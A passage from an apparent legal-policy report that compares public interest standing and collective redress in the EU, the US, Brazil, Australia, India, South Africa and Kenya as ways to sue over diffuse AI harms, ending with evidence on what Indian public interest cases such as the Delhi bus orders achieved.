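| Directive, injunction | A qualified entity | An order to stop a breach, without proof of loss |
| Directive, redress | A qualified entity | Compensation, repair or refunds for the consumers in the case |
| GDPR, with authorisation | A non-profit acting for a particular person | An order, and compensation where national law allows |
| GDPR, without authorisation | A non-profit, where national law allows | An order to stop a breach |
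| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | An investigation, if the regulator decides to open one |

A post on the legal blog Transformative Private Law argues that the GDPR rules out compensation claims brought without the affected people's authorisation. Dutch organisations have brought such claims anyway, under a national law that includes people automatically unless they opt out. BEUC counts 16 collective GDPR actions in the Netherlands since 2020, with claims totalling more than €80 billion. The organisations have had trouble proving compensable damage, particularly for loss of control over data.

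### People and interests left out

The directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession. A freelance illustrator whose pictures a developer used without permission is in business, so the directive does not protect her, although copyright law may. The same blog post gives the examples of workers scored by software, students ranked by it for admission and welfare claimants flagged by it for fraud. They may suffer much the same treatment as consumers, on the same scale, but a consumer organisation cannot use the directive on their behalf.

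Its main concern is groups that exist only because a model created them. A system may sort people into "likely defaulters" or "susceptible users" based on patterns in their behaviour. The members do not know each other or the label, and may drop out of the group when the system updates its predictions, so they are unlikely to opt in to a lawsuit over the classification.

This problem is serious for compensation but less so for injunctions. If an online lender's model treats some customers unlawfully, those customers are consumers however the model classifies them, and an order to stop would protect them all without a list of names. The problem is greatest when the people affected are not consumers, or when they need compensation as well as an end to the practice.

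A recent Dutch ruling could make it harder to sue on behalf of people who do not know that they have been harmed. A foundation called The Privacy Collective sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about ten million internet users, over cookies and advertising profiles. It offered "likes" on its website as evidence of public support, and an appeal court accepted them. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the appeal court's standard was too low. The foundation must show that a sufficiently large part of the group supports the case, and it cannot rely on anonymous clicks unless it connects them to individuals. The rule protects people from a representative they never chose, but few people will support a case about profiling if they do not know the profiling happened.

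Bird & Bird's *Consumer claims in the EU* notes that Dutch courts are more lenient with class actions that have an idealistic purpose, many of which concern environmental and social issues. Such actions may be a better route for diffuse AI harm, where a claimant is likely to want a change in conduct rather than damages.

The directive is least suited to harm to society as a whole. In Smuha's example of a campaign that uses AI to manipulate voters, a citizen the campaign never targeted has not been harmed as a consumer.

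### Smuha's proposal for a right to go to court

Smuha proposes giving the public rights concerning AI, modelled on the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 United Nations treaty. The treaty gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge them in court. Under Smuha's proposal, a public authority that wanted to use AI in its decisions would first have to assess the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment and invite comments. If it skipped these steps or broke other rules on AI, any member of society could challenge its decision in court without showing personal harm.

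The proposal makes the case much easier to prove. A judge can check whether the authority published an assessment, and does not have to measure any damage to the rule of law. But an authority could complete every step and still choose a harmful system. Smuha therefore also wants substantive standards, independent audits and a public body to monitor AI's effects on society.

Her main proposal concerns public authorities, but private companies build most general-purpose AI. She suggests exploring whether the same rights could apply to private services that have become part of public life, such as social media platforms, while protecting trade secrets. A widely used chatbot might qualify, but legislators would have to decide how many users or how much influence would be enough.

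The environmental precedent is also less open than she suggests. The Aarhus Convention lets countries limit some challenges to people with a sufficient interest or an impaired right, though it treats environmental organisations that meet national requirements as meeting this test. Since 2023, members of the public have been able to ask EU institutions to review their own environmental decisions without showing personal injury, but only with the support of at least 4,000 people from five or more member states. Environmental law often relies on recognised organisations or large groups, as the directive does.

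Smuha criticised the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act for not giving citizens and organisations even a right to complain. Article 85 of the final Act added that right, but legislators did not adopt the wider right to go to court that she had proposed.

### American states as claimants

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007) shows how a public claimant can succeed over a diffuse harm even under a strict standing rule. The agency had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts and other states sued, and the Court held 5–4 that Massachusetts had standing.

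Massachusetts was losing coastal land it owned to rising seas, which gave it a concrete injury even though climate change affects everyone. Congress had also created a right to challenge this kind of refusal to regulate by the Environmental Protection Agency. New American cars produced only a small share of the world's emissions, but the majority thought it enough that regulation would slow the damage. It added that states deserve "special solicitude" because, on joining the Union, they gave up powers they might otherwise have used to protect themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that the Court had no basis for a looser test for states, and that harm to humanity at large was a matter for Congress and the president.

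To sue over AI, a state would need to show a loss of its own, comparable to the loss of coastline. An AI-assisted attack on its computer systems might qualify, since the state would have to pay for the damage. A decline in public trust would be much harder to present as the state's own loss. The Court has also been less generous to states since. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), it held that two states could not challenge federal officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts, and repeated that a state cannot sue the federal government on behalf of its citizens.

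Winning does not guarantee regulation either. The 2007 ruling required the EPA to give reasons based on the statute. The agency found in 2009 that greenhouse gases endangered the public, then revoked that finding in February 2026.

A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can usually sue a company in state court under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. The federal standing rule does not apply in state court, and many of these laws let the state seek penalties and an injunction without proving that any particular customer lost money.

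In June 2025 Utah sued Snap, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, partly over My AI, a chatbot Snap launched using OpenAI's technology. The state alleged that Snap had exposed children to a product that could give them harmful advice, and had misled users about safety and their data. Utah sued the chatbot's deployer but not the developer of the underlying model. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, alleging that it had failed to keep children away from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm.

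Attorneys general can also pressure companies without suing. In August 2025, 44 of them sent leading AI companies a joint letter warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. These efforts have concentrated on injuries to identifiable young people, whose claims already have the best chance in court. They help with harms that are too small or too costly for individual families to pursue, but do much less about harms such as the erosion of trust.

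### Brazil's public civil action

Brazil's legislation goes further by letting courts protect diffuse interests in their own right. A 1985 law created the public civil action for harm to the environment, consumers and cultural heritage, and the action was later extended to any other diffuse or collective interest. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 defines a diffuse interest as one that is indivisible and belongs to people who cannot be individually identified and are linked only by factual circumstances. The fairness of an election or the reliability of public information could plausibly fit that definition.

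Prosecutors, public defenders, government bodies and associations can bring these actions. An association must normally have existed for at least a year and have a relevant purpose, but a judge may waive the one-year rule when the public interest is clear. Associations do not pay the other side's costs unless they sue in bad faith. If an association abandons a well-founded case, prosecutors or another authorised body can take it over.

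The law also allows damages for diffuse harm to go into a public fund that pays to repair the harm or support similar interests, so the court does not have to divide the money among unidentified people.

The consumer organisation Idec used the procedure in 2018 against ViaQuatro, which runs a metro line in São Paulo. The company had installed advertising screens with cameras that estimated passengers' age, sex and emotions without asking for consent. A court ordered it to stop and to pay 100,000 reais in collective damages, and an appeal court later raised the sum to 500,000. No individual passenger had to prove a loss. A claimant suing over a general-purpose model would find it harder to show which uses had caused the harm, because ViaQuatro's system did one specialised task at known stations.

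### Robodebt and the cost of suing

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of claiming too much welfare under a scheme called Robodebt. It spread their annual income evenly over the year, although many had earned it in only part of the year, and demanded that they repay the supposed overpayments. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, use the scheme to ask what public interest lawsuits can do about automated decisions.

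Tribunal decisions, news reports and official inquiries had failed to stop the scheme. In a class action settlement, the government agreed to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices. Fraser and Stardust conclude that the threat of liability stopped the scheme. They give less weight to an earlier individual case that Deanna Amato brought with help from a public legal aid body. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful, and by then it had stopped relying on averaged income alone.

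The claimants in both cases had received demands for money, so standing was not the difficulty. The debts harmed a very large number of people individually, and harms that are not documented in this way would be harder to litigate. The parties settled the class action, so it produced no binding ruling on automated decisions.

Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 people, including barristers, solicitors, academics and consumer advocates. They found the first participants through their own professional networks, then asked them to recommend others. The interviews are good evidence of how people in the field think, but they cannot show how often such suits succeed.

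People with experience of litigation were the most enthusiastic about it. Others called it a last resort or a stopgap until better regulation arrived. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who had long served on a government appeals tribunal, pointed out that courts can usually decide only whether a government decision was lawful, not whether it was a good one. Another scholar, Vicki Sentas, warned that a lawsuit could entrench the injustice it was meant to remove.

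Cost is a major obstacle in Australia, where a claimant who loses may have to pay the other side's lawyers as well. A group that sues for the public risks its own money for a benefit that goes mostly to others. Evidence is another obstacle, because claimants often cannot see how a system reached its decisions. The paper calls for greater transparency and better funding. A public official can meet some of these needs. Australia's consumer regulator, which has public money and legal powers to demand information, successfully sued the travel website Trivago over misleading claims about how its algorithm ranked hotels.

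### Who chooses the cases

Requiring approval stops people from suing in the public's name just to attract attention or embarrass a rival, which a more open rule would allow. A consumer organisation has a reputation to protect and publishes its sources of income, and it can bring one well-prepared case instead of the many weak ones that individuals might bring. The people it represents are also less likely to be harmed by a precedent from a case that a stranger brought on their behalf and lost.

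The drawback of these suits is that someone other than the affected public decides which harms reach a court. A government that approves claimants can favour groups that are unlikely to challenge it. This matters most when the government is the defendant, as in Robodebt. Most American state attorneys general are elected, which gives voters some control but also encourages attorneys general to choose popular causes. Regulators may lack the staff to act even when they want to. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study that judged the planned resources of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people work on supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

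Investors have an even clearer reason to be selective, because they need a share of a large payment and an injunction against an opaque system produces no money. Most of the cases described in the March and September 2026 issues of BEUC's newsletter concerned prices, fees or refunds. This pattern fits investors' incentives, although a consumer newsletter would naturally concentrate on such cases anyway. Investors have little reason to fund a suit over an AI harm that causes no measurable loss to each person, even if it affects the whole electorate.

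Brazil reduces these problems by giving several independent bodies the same power to sue. If a prosecutor declines to act, a public defender or an association can still bring the case. The EU could do something similar by approving trade unions, civil rights groups and election monitors to sue over AI, each for harms within its field. People not already represented by such an organisation would still have to persuade one to take their case.

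## How Indian public interest litigation lets strangers sue

In India, a person can sue over a harm to the public without having been injured themselves or getting official approval. They can file a writ petition, an application to enforce rights, directly in the Supreme Court or in one of the 25 High Courts, each of which covers one or more states. This is called public interest litigation (PIL). Judges developed it without a statute, by reinterpreting the Constitution from the late 1970s onwards.

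### Why the Supreme Court relaxed standing

Independent India inherited the English rule that a claimant must be enforcing a personal right. Its judges began to abandon this rule after the Emergency of June 1975 to March 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government suspended basic rights and detained thousands of people without trial. Most High Courts had insisted that the government at least obey its own detention law. In *A.D.M. Jabalpur v. Shivkant Shukla* (1976), the Supreme Court overruled them and left detainees with almost no way to challenge their imprisonment. P.N. Bhagwati, the judge who later did most to create public interest litigation (PIL), voted with the majority. Desai and Muralidhar (2000), in *Public Interest Litigation*, describe the growth of PIL as partly a reaction to the criticism that followed the decision.

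The Court also had an older reputation to repair. Balakrishnan (2008), then Chief Justice of India, recalled in his lecture *Growth of Public Interest Litigation in India* that the Court had often sided with landowners against land reform in the 1950s and 1960s, and that many people saw it as a court for those who could afford it. Bhagwati and another judge, V.R. Krishna Iyer, had been writing official reports on legal aid since the early 1970s. Their joint 1977 report presented lawsuits on behalf of the poor as a supplement to legal aid. The government that won the 1977 election was weak, which gave the judges room to experiment.

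In 1978 the Court also began to read Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, much more broadly. Later judgments held that it includes rights to livelihood, health and a clean environment. This broader reading mattered as much as the change in standing, because a petitioner who has suffered no injury must still show that someone's rights, or the law, are at stake.

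### Representative standing and citizen standing

The leading statement of the rule is *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India*, which the Supreme Court of India decided at the end of 1981 (reported in 1982). The law minister had written to the states' chief ministers, asking them to get the consent of additional judges (judges on temporary appointments) to transfers to High Courts in other states. Several lawyers sued, arguing that this threatened the independence of the courts. As Supreme Court Online recounts, the government's side objected that the letter had not harmed the lawyers, and that any rights it had violated belonged to the additional judges, who had not sued.

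Bhagwati traced the objection to English cases going back to 1880, in which courts assumed that every lawsuit concerns one person's right and another's matching duty. That assumption suits a contract dispute better than a complaint about a government. The seven judges broadly agreed that the lawyers could sue. The lawyers lost the larger argument, about how much say the government should have in appointing judges, but the rule on standing remained in place.

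The rule has two branches. One, representative standing, lets any member of the public apply to a court on behalf of people who have suffered a legal wrong but cannot sue because of poverty, helplessness, disability or social or economic disadvantage. In a 1979 case, for example, a lawyer petitioned on behalf of prisoners in the state of Bihar, many of whom had waited for trial longer than the maximum sentence for their alleged offences. The prisoners had injuries that even an American federal court would recognise, and the lawyer only provided access to a judge.

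Citizen standing applies when a public authority breaks the law or neglects a duty and so injures the public in general. Anyone who acts in good faith and has a "sufficient interest" may sue. Bhagwati wrote explicitly of protecting "diffused" rights and interests. He reasoned that if nobody could sue over such an injury, officials could ignore the limits on their powers with impunity. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in the mifepristone case.

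An older case from the Bombay High Court shows how citizen standing works. Piloo Mody complained that three Maharashtra state ministers had leased valuable public land far too cheaply. He had no claim to the land and had lost no more than any other resident. The court let him sue, found that the government had granted the leases in bad faith, and ordered the tenants to pay a third more rent or give the land back.

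Bhagwati left judges to decide in each case what counts as a sufficient interest, but he excluded busybodies and people who sue for personal profit or political advantage. He also said that an outsider cannot challenge an official decision in the name of the public if it mainly affects particular people and they willingly accept it. The Supreme Court has also mostly kept PIL out of criminal trials and disputes over public employment. It even refused to let the National Commission for Women intervene in the case of a woman sentenced to death.

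### Which branch an AI claim would use

Some claims about AI would fit representative standing. If a state government's software for detecting welfare fraud wrongly cut off food rations to thousands of poor families, a lawyer or activist could petition on their behalf. The harm would be widespread, but each family would have its own injury, and the government would have a list of their names.

A claim over a truly diffuse harm would usually need citizen standing. If deepfakes distort an election, for example, the voters as a group are not too poor or helpless to sue. The 500 unidentifiable victims in the earlier chatbot example are a harder case, because a judge might accept their position as a kind of helplessness, though it is very different from a prisoner's.

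Citizen standing is more contested because it lacks PIL's original justification, which was to help people who could not reach a court. A lawyer who petitions for prisoners can ask them what they want, and the court can check the lawyer's account of their situation. A citizen who petitions about the fairness of elections has no specific group to consult and decides alone what the public interest requires. Such a petition also resembles the generalised grievance that American federal courts leave to politics.

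The Supreme Court's summaries of public interest litigation (PIL) leave unclear whether it is only for disadvantaged people. In a 2003 case about the Guruvayoor temple, the Court listed principles that describe PIL mainly as a way to help disadvantaged people who cannot come to court. But one of those principles is that the Court will not hesitate to act whenever a large number of people suffer injustice.

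The narrower description of PIL, as a remedy only for people who cannot sue for themselves, can be used against petitions about elections. In *Dr. Subramanian Swamy v. The Election Commission of India and others* (Allahabad High Court, 2007), Swamy, a politician, alleged that a parliamentary candidate had misstated her education in a sworn declaration. The Election Commission's lawyer replied that rival candidates, their parties and the local voters could sue for themselves, so PIL did not apply. Respondents could make the same argument against almost any petition about AI and elections.

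In practice, Indian courts hear many citizen petitions. Desai and Muralidhar think the two branches, though separate in origin, have merged. In 2002, in a case brought by a campaign group, the Supreme Court held that voters have a right to know candidates' criminal records, assets and education. A petitioner concerned about deepfakes could build on that right, since a voter who sees convincing fakes is arguably worse informed than one who sees nothing. But the limits of citizen standing are still unsettled, and one question before the judges in the 2026 Sabarimala temple hearing was whether outsiders may use PIL to challenge a religious group's practices.

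A Madras High Court judgment about the riots that followed Indira Gandhi's assassination, as summarised by elaw.in, ties citizen standing to an "act or omission of the State or a public authority". A petitioner who relies on this rule to sue over AI must therefore identify something that a public body did or failed to do.

### From petition to final order

A case can begin with a letter. Article 32 of the Constitution lets people go to the Supreme Court by "appropriate proceedings". According to WHO's *Simplified Rules of Procedure and Evidence to Facilitate Enforcement Action* (2023), the Court decided that "appropriate" refers to the purpose of the proceedings, not their form. One early case started when a prisoner wrote to a judge about a warder's brutal assault on another inmate.

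Letters now face more obstacles. The Supreme Court of India's *Compilation of Guidelines to Be Followed for Entertaining Letters/Petitions Received*, which dates from 1988 and has changed several times since, provides for a screening office called the PIL Cell. The office passes on only letters that fall into one of ten categories. Most of these concern people in serious trouble, such as prisoners, riot victims and bonded labourers (people who have to work to pay off a debt). A letter about AI would probably have to rely on the phrase "other matters of public importance", which comes at the end of the category for pollution and food safety. If the letter passed, a judge chosen by the Chief Justice would decide what to do with it.

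A formal writ petition is the more realistic choice for a complicated subject. The Delhi High Court's rules (2024) require petitioners to describe their background and any qualifications that make them competent to take up the cause, and to list any earlier PILs they have filed. Petitioners must also promise to pay costs if ordered, state that they have the means, and report what they have already asked the authorities to do and what reply they got. Someone worried about chatbots would therefore normally write to the responsible ministry first. In the Punjab and Haryana High Court, staff may also check a petitioner's background.

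The judges then decide whether to admit the petition, and many cases end at this stage. Swamy took his complaint about the candidate to the Supreme Court before he tried the Allahabad High Court. The Supreme Court's order consisted of the word "Heard" and one sentence dismissing the petition. A petitioner can't tell from such an order whether the problem was standing, evidence or the subject itself.

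If the judges want to hear more, they send notice to the government, which answers in a sworn statement called a counter-affidavit. The petitioner can reply with another affidavit. The judges usually decide from these papers, without hearing witnesses. One weakness, Balakrishnan points out, is that no lower court has collected evidence, because the case starts in one of the highest courts. Judges try to make up for this by sending commissioners to investigate or appointing expert committees.

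Courts may also appoint an amicus curiae, a lawyer who assists the court without representing a party. An amicus is useful when the petitioner has no lawyer or is too committed to the cause to present it calmly, but can also sideline the petitioner. Desai and Muralidhar leave open whether petitioners then depend on the amicus to get their views heard.

While the case continues, the court can issue interim orders, for example to halt a project or to require the government to report on a problem by a certain date. PIL cases can last for years, so an interim order may affect people more than the final judgment.

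Petitioners cannot always withdraw a public interest case. Sheela Barse, a journalist, brought one about children held in jails, then tried to withdraw it because she was frustrated that state governments kept asking for more time. The Supreme Court refused, on the ground that only a private litigant may abandon a claim, and continued without her. An AI safety group could likewise lose control of its petition, and the court could make a ruling that the group did not want.

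The case ends when the court dismisses it, tells the petitioner to take the matter up with the government, or issues directions. The court may instead keep the case open after issuing directions and supervise the results, a practice called continuing mandamus. Dalmia (2026), in *The Changing Paradigm of Public Interest Litigation in India*, sees a recent shift towards giving this supervision to other bodies. In a January 2026 judgment about menstrual hygiene in schools, for example, the Supreme Court assigned it to national and state commissions for children's rights.

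### Cases that a court starts itself

Indian courts can also open a case without a petitioner (*suo motu*, or "on their own motion"). A judge may do so after reading a newspaper report or receiving a letter that describes a wider problem. The court gives the case its own title, sends notice to the government and usually appoints an amicus to do the work of a petitioner's lawyer.

In October 2025, for example, an elderly couple wrote to the Supreme Court about fraudsters who had posed as officials, shown them forged court orders and taken their savings. The Court opened a case about this type of fraud in general. In December it told the Central Bureau of Investigation, the main federal investigative agency, to look into such scams nationwide.

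This power could be valuable for AI harms that nobody has the money or knowledge to litigate. It also removes the last outside check on standing, because the judges who choose the subject also decide whether the case is worth hearing. They are more likely to choose problems in the news than slow ones, such as a loss of trust in information.

### Article 32 and Article 226

A petitioner can file in the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the Constitution or in a High Court under Article 226.

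| | Article 32 | Article 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Supreme Court | High Court |
| What a petitioner can enforce | Fundamental rights | Fundamental rights and other legal rights and duties |
| Status | Going to the Court is itself a fundamental right | The High Court has discretion |
| Geographical reach | All of India | The High Court's territory, and disputes that arise at least partly within it |
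| Additional power | Under Article 142, any order needed for "complete justice" | No equivalent |

Article 226 would suit many AI petitions better than Article 32. If a regulator ignores a statutory duty, a High Court can order it to act even if nobody's fundamental rights are at stake. The Supreme Court also often tells petitioners to try a High Court first. The advantage of going to the Supreme Court is that its rulings on the law bind every other court in India, whereas two High Courts can reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

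### Why a private AI developer is hard to sue

Most fundamental rights in the Indian Constitution protect people from "the State", which under Article 12 covers the central and state governments, their legislatures, and local or "other authorities". In 2002 the Supreme Court decided that a body counts as such an authority if the government dominates it financially, functionally and administratively. Google and OpenAI clearly do not qualify. An Indian company that trains a model on government-subsidised computing power probably does not either, because a subsidy does not amount to control.

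If a public body deploys the model, the problem largely disappears. Police who used a foreign company's model to decide whom to search would still be bound by fundamental rights. A court could order the police to stop, but the order would not affect the model's other uses.

A few fundamental rights apply between private parties, including the bans on untouchability, forced labour and child labour in hazardous work. Article 226 is also broader than Article 12, because it lets High Courts issue writs to "any person or authority". Judges have used this wording against private bodies that perform public functions. In 2005, for instance, the Supreme Court held that the board that runs Indian cricket was not part of the State, but that High Courts could still review how it performed public functions.

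In 2003 the Supreme Court held that a private bank did not become subject to writs just because it served the public under heavy regulation. The ruling suggests that a chatbot doesn't perform a public function simply because hundreds of millions of people consult it, though a petitioner might argue that it does. An AI developer looks more like the bank than like the cricket board, unless a statute gives it a public duty.

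### Asking the court to make the government regulate

The simplest way around the problem is to sue the government for failing to control the company. The petitioner asks for a mandamus, which orders a public authority to perform a legal duty. This fits the wording of citizen standing because the public wrong is the authority's failure to act. It also avoids the American difficulty of showing exactly how a developer would respond to regulation.

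The petition is strongest if a law already requires the authority to act. A court can order a regulator to decide a complaint about a chatbot, but it cannot order Parliament to pass an AI law, and judges are reluctant to choose a policy for the government. In *Narmada Bachao Andolan v. Union of India* (2000), a case about a large dam, the Supreme Court described courts as "ill-equipped to adjudicate on a policy decision". The Court has occasionally filled a gap in the law itself, as in 1997, when it wrote rules against sexual harassment at work that bound private employers until Parliament legislated. Writing such rules is much harder for a technology whose risks experts still dispute. A government can also satisfy many court orders to act by setting up a committee.

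A foreign developer may have no office or assets in India, so it can ignore an Indian court more easily than an Indian company can. The government can apply more pressure by ordering internet providers to block a service, as it did with the video app TikTok in 2020. But blocking a general-purpose model would also cut off its harmless uses, and people could still run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

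### Enforcing rights directly against a company

*Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (2023) offers a more direct route. The case began after a state minister publicly dismissed a gang rape as a political conspiracy, and the victims' family went to court. Four of the five judges held that people can enforce the rights to free speech and to life, in Articles 19 and 21, against someone other than the State.

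A petitioner could rely on this to argue that a developer violates Article 21 when it releases a chatbot that endangers users' lives. The petitioner would not need to show that the government failed to act. The majority also held that the State has a duty to protect life and liberty against threats from private parties, which strengthens a petition asking for regulation.

However, the majority gave little guidance on what a private party must do to respect these rights or what remedy a court should give. Justice B.V. Nagarathna disagreed with the majority and thought that, with narrow exceptions, people wronged by a private party should use ordinary law instead of a constitutional petition. A court applying the majority's view would also have to weigh the interests of the company and of users who find the product helpful.

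The same judgment could hinder petitions about misinformation, because the judges held that the State may restrict speech only on grounds listed in the Constitution, such as defamation and public order, and that courts may not add grounds to protect other rights. A petitioner would have trouble using Article 21 to obtain a general ban on political deepfakes, for example, because damage to public trust is not a listed ground.

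### The oleum gas judgment

Indian judges have also used PIL to make the law stricter for private companies. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal disaster, oleum gas leaked from Shriram's factory in Delhi. The lawyer M.C. Mehta already had a petition before the Supreme Court about the danger the factory posed. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, reported in 1987, the Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity is absolutely liable for the harm an accident causes, even if the company took every reasonable care or a stranger caused the accident. The older English rule for dangerous things that escape from land allowed some such defences. The Court added that larger and richer companies should pay more, so that the award deters them.

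The argument for extending this to AI is that a developer profits from a risk it understands better than anyone else, so it should pay for the harm that results. This was much of the Court's reasoning about chemicals. It might persuade a judge if a model helped someone make a biological weapon. It is less persuasive for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since people do not usually call a product inherently dangerous because it is sometimes wrong.

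Absolute liability also removes only the need to prove fault, so the injured users in the chatbot example would still have to prove causation. A harm such as loss of trust may not involve an accident.

The Court did not decide whether Shriram was part of the State, and it left people affected by the gas to claim compensation in the ordinary courts. In 1991 the Chief Justice suggested that the principle of absolute liability had not been necessary to the decision and so was not binding. In 1996 the Court treated it as binding and applied it to chemical plants that had polluted the soil and water of a village in Rajasthan.

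### Ordinary representative suits

Groups in India can also sue private companies without PIL. Under a rule in the Code of Civil Procedure of 1908, one or more people may sue on behalf of everyone with the "same interest", if the court gives permission and the others receive notice. Chambers' *Collective Redress & Class Actions 2025* (2025) explains that a common grievance can meet the "same interest" requirement, and that the judgment normally binds the whole group. Consumers can bring a similar complaint before a consumer commission, and a public body, the Central Consumer Protection Authority, can order recalls and refunds for consumers as a class. These routes avoid the problem of Article 12, so they would suit customers misled in the same way by a chatbot. Unlike a PIL petitioner, the person who brings a representative suit must share the group's interest.

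A less familiar provision, section 91 of the same code, comes closer to PIL. It lets two or more people, with the court's permission, sue over a public nuisance or another wrongful act that affects the public, even if they have suffered no special damage. They could in principle sue a private AI developer, but they would have to show that its conduct was wrongful and go through the slower procedure of an ordinary civil court.

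### Written rules in South Africa and Kenya

South Africa and Kenya put public interest standing into their constitutions instead of leaving it to judges. Section 38 of South Africa's 1996 Constitution lets "anyone acting in the public interest" go to court over a threat to a right in the Bill of Rights. Suing for someone who cannot act in their own name is a separate ground, so a petitioner does not have to find a disadvantaged victim. South African judges check whether the case is genuinely in the public interest and consider, among other things, whether there is another reasonable way to bring it. Article 22 of Kenya's 2010 Constitution has similar wording, and Article 258 extends standing to any violation of the Constitution. Both countries also deal with private defendants more explicitly than India does. South Africa's Bill of Rights binds companies where the nature of the right makes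 this suitable, and Kenya's binds "all persons". A petitioner there could name an AI developer without first arguing that it resembles the State, but would still need to show which right it had violated. Removing these standing clauses would require a constitutional amendment, whereas India's Supreme Court could narrow its own rule in a single judgment.

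## What public interest litigation has achieved in India

Indian courts have heard public interest cases since the late 1970s, long enough to check what some of them changed. Three of the best known each resemble part of a possible claim about AI. In Delhi, a lawyer sued over air pollution that affected everyone in the city, and the Supreme Court eventually imposed a technical standard on buses. In *Vishaka v. State of Rajasthan* (1997), the Court wrote rules on sexual harassment for employers because Parliament had not. In the right to food case, which began in 2001, it made the government's own welfare schemes legally enforceable. These are famous successes, so they show what public interest litigation can do but not how often it works, and judges have also used it to clear slums.

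### Cleaner buses in Delhi

M.C. Mehta, the lawyer in the oleum gas case, filed a separate petition about Delhi's air pollution in December 1985. He asked the Court to make officials use the powers they already had under the Air Act of 1981. Because he was not seeking compensation, it did not matter that no resident could have shown which of the city's vehicles had made them ill.

Narain and Bell (2005), in *Who Changed Delhi's Air?*, used court orders, official reports and newspapers to reconstruct what followed. At first the Court mostly asked questions, as in 1986, when it told the Delhi administration to report what it had done about pollution. New laws and emission limits followed, but officials rarely enforced them. In 1991 the judges decided that the subject was too technical for them and had the environment ministry set up a committee, whose members included Mehta and a representative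 of the car industry. The committee recommended phasing out leaded petrol. The ministry opposed this, even though it had announced its own plan for unleaded petrol in 1989. The Court ordered the change in 1994, and Delhi met the April 1995 deadline.

Much the same happened with old vehicles. In October 1997 the Delhi government announced that it would retire old taxis, buses and other commercial vehicles in stages. It dropped the plan four months later, with an election approaching and drivers protesting. In July 1998 the Court gave the government until October to ban commercial vehicles more than 15 years old. It later extended the deadline to the end of the year for the newer ones, but the oldest, about 9,350, went off the road on time.

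The best-known order concerned compressed natural gas (CNG), which burns more cleanly than diesel. In January 1998, at the Court's direction, the ministry created the Environment Pollution (Prevention and Control) Authority, an expert body. Its members included officials, a director of a car company and Anil Agarwal, who ran the Centre for Science and Environment, a campaigning research group. The authority proposed moving the whole bus fleet to CNG, and the Court made this compulsory in July 1998.

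Compliance took more than four years. Gas, filling stations and new buses were in short supply, and the public responded with strikes and protests when operators who had not converted lost permission to run. *Public Interest Litigation in India* (Gauri, 2009) reports that opponents also disputed the facts, with Delhi's health minister denying that air pollution increased the risk of heart or lung disease and manufacturers arguing that conversion was not cost-effective. Gauri credits the Court's technical committees with helping to establish which claims were accurate. The Court refused to reconsider its decision, and by December 2002 all of the city's diesel buses had converted.

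Narain and Bell conclude that the Court mainly forced the government to carry out policies it had already announced. It also gave politicians someone else to blame for unpopular measures. This is convincing for leaded petrol and old vehicles, but less so for the buses. Officials had talked about encouraging CNG, and the city's transport company had tested a few CNG buses, but neither the Delhi government nor the ministry had proposed converting the entire fleet. That proposal came from a body created at the Court's request.

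### What happened to the air

In *The Impact of Delhi's CNG Program on Air Quality*, Narain and Krupnick (2007) used monthly pollution data from 1990 to 2005 to estimate the effects of several policies, and found that converting the buses helped reduce carbon monoxide, sulphur dioxide and PM10 (particles small enough to inhale). Simpler before-and-after comparisons also show less carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide, but no significant change in PM10 and a rise in nitrogen oxides. The evidence that the order reduced carbon monoxide and sulphur dioxide is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced PM10.

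In *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India*, Greenstone and Hanna (2014) looked beyond Delhi, using air quality records from about 140 cities for 1986 to 2007. They compared cities that adopted a policy with cities that did not, before and after the change. They also adjusted for existing trends, which matters because the policies often went to cities where pollution was already getting worse.

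One policy required new petrol cars to have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. It began in four large cities in 1995 and spread to 45 more in 1998. After five years, particulate pollution was 48.6 micrograms per cubic metre lower than the earlier trend predicted, a difference equal to 19 percent of the national average for 1987 to 1990. Sulphur dioxide was lower by 69 percent of its average. Greenstone and Hanna estimated that infant mortality fell by 0.64 deaths per 1,000 births, but this estimate used data from fewer cities and was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

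The other policy was a series of Supreme Court orders telling 17 cities to produce action plans against pollution. Greenstone and Hanna found no clear effect on particulates or sulphur dioxide and only weak evidence of a fall in nitrogen dioxide. Their main analysis followed these cities for just three years after the orders, so it could have missed slower improvements. The plans were also harder to enforce than the catalytic converter rule. Officials could refuse to register a new car without a converter, whereas a plan might combine new roads, cleaner fuel and limits on industry, each of which somebody had to carry out.

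The converter results are not clear evidence of what the Court achieved. Greenstone and Hanna attribute the converter rule to the Court. Narain and Bell trace it to the environment ministry, though they think the Court may have prompted the ministry by raising the subject in 1990. The large fall in sulphur dioxide is also puzzling, because converters are not designed to remove that gas. Its upward trend broke a year before the policy began, which suggests that something else, perhaps cleaner fuel, partly caused the fall.

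A narrower order produced better evidence of an effect on health. According to Ideas for India's *Ganga pollution cases* (2016), the Supreme Court told tanneries in Kanpur, a city on the Ganges, to clean up or shut down in 1987. A World Bank paper, *Can environmental policy reduce infant mortality?* (2016), uses a similar comparison and finds that the ruling reduced both river pollution and deaths among babies in their first month. Greenstone and Hanna had found no benefit from the government's national plan for cleaning rivers, which divided the work among many agencies and had no dedicated funding, whereas the Kanpur order threatened a specific industry with closure.

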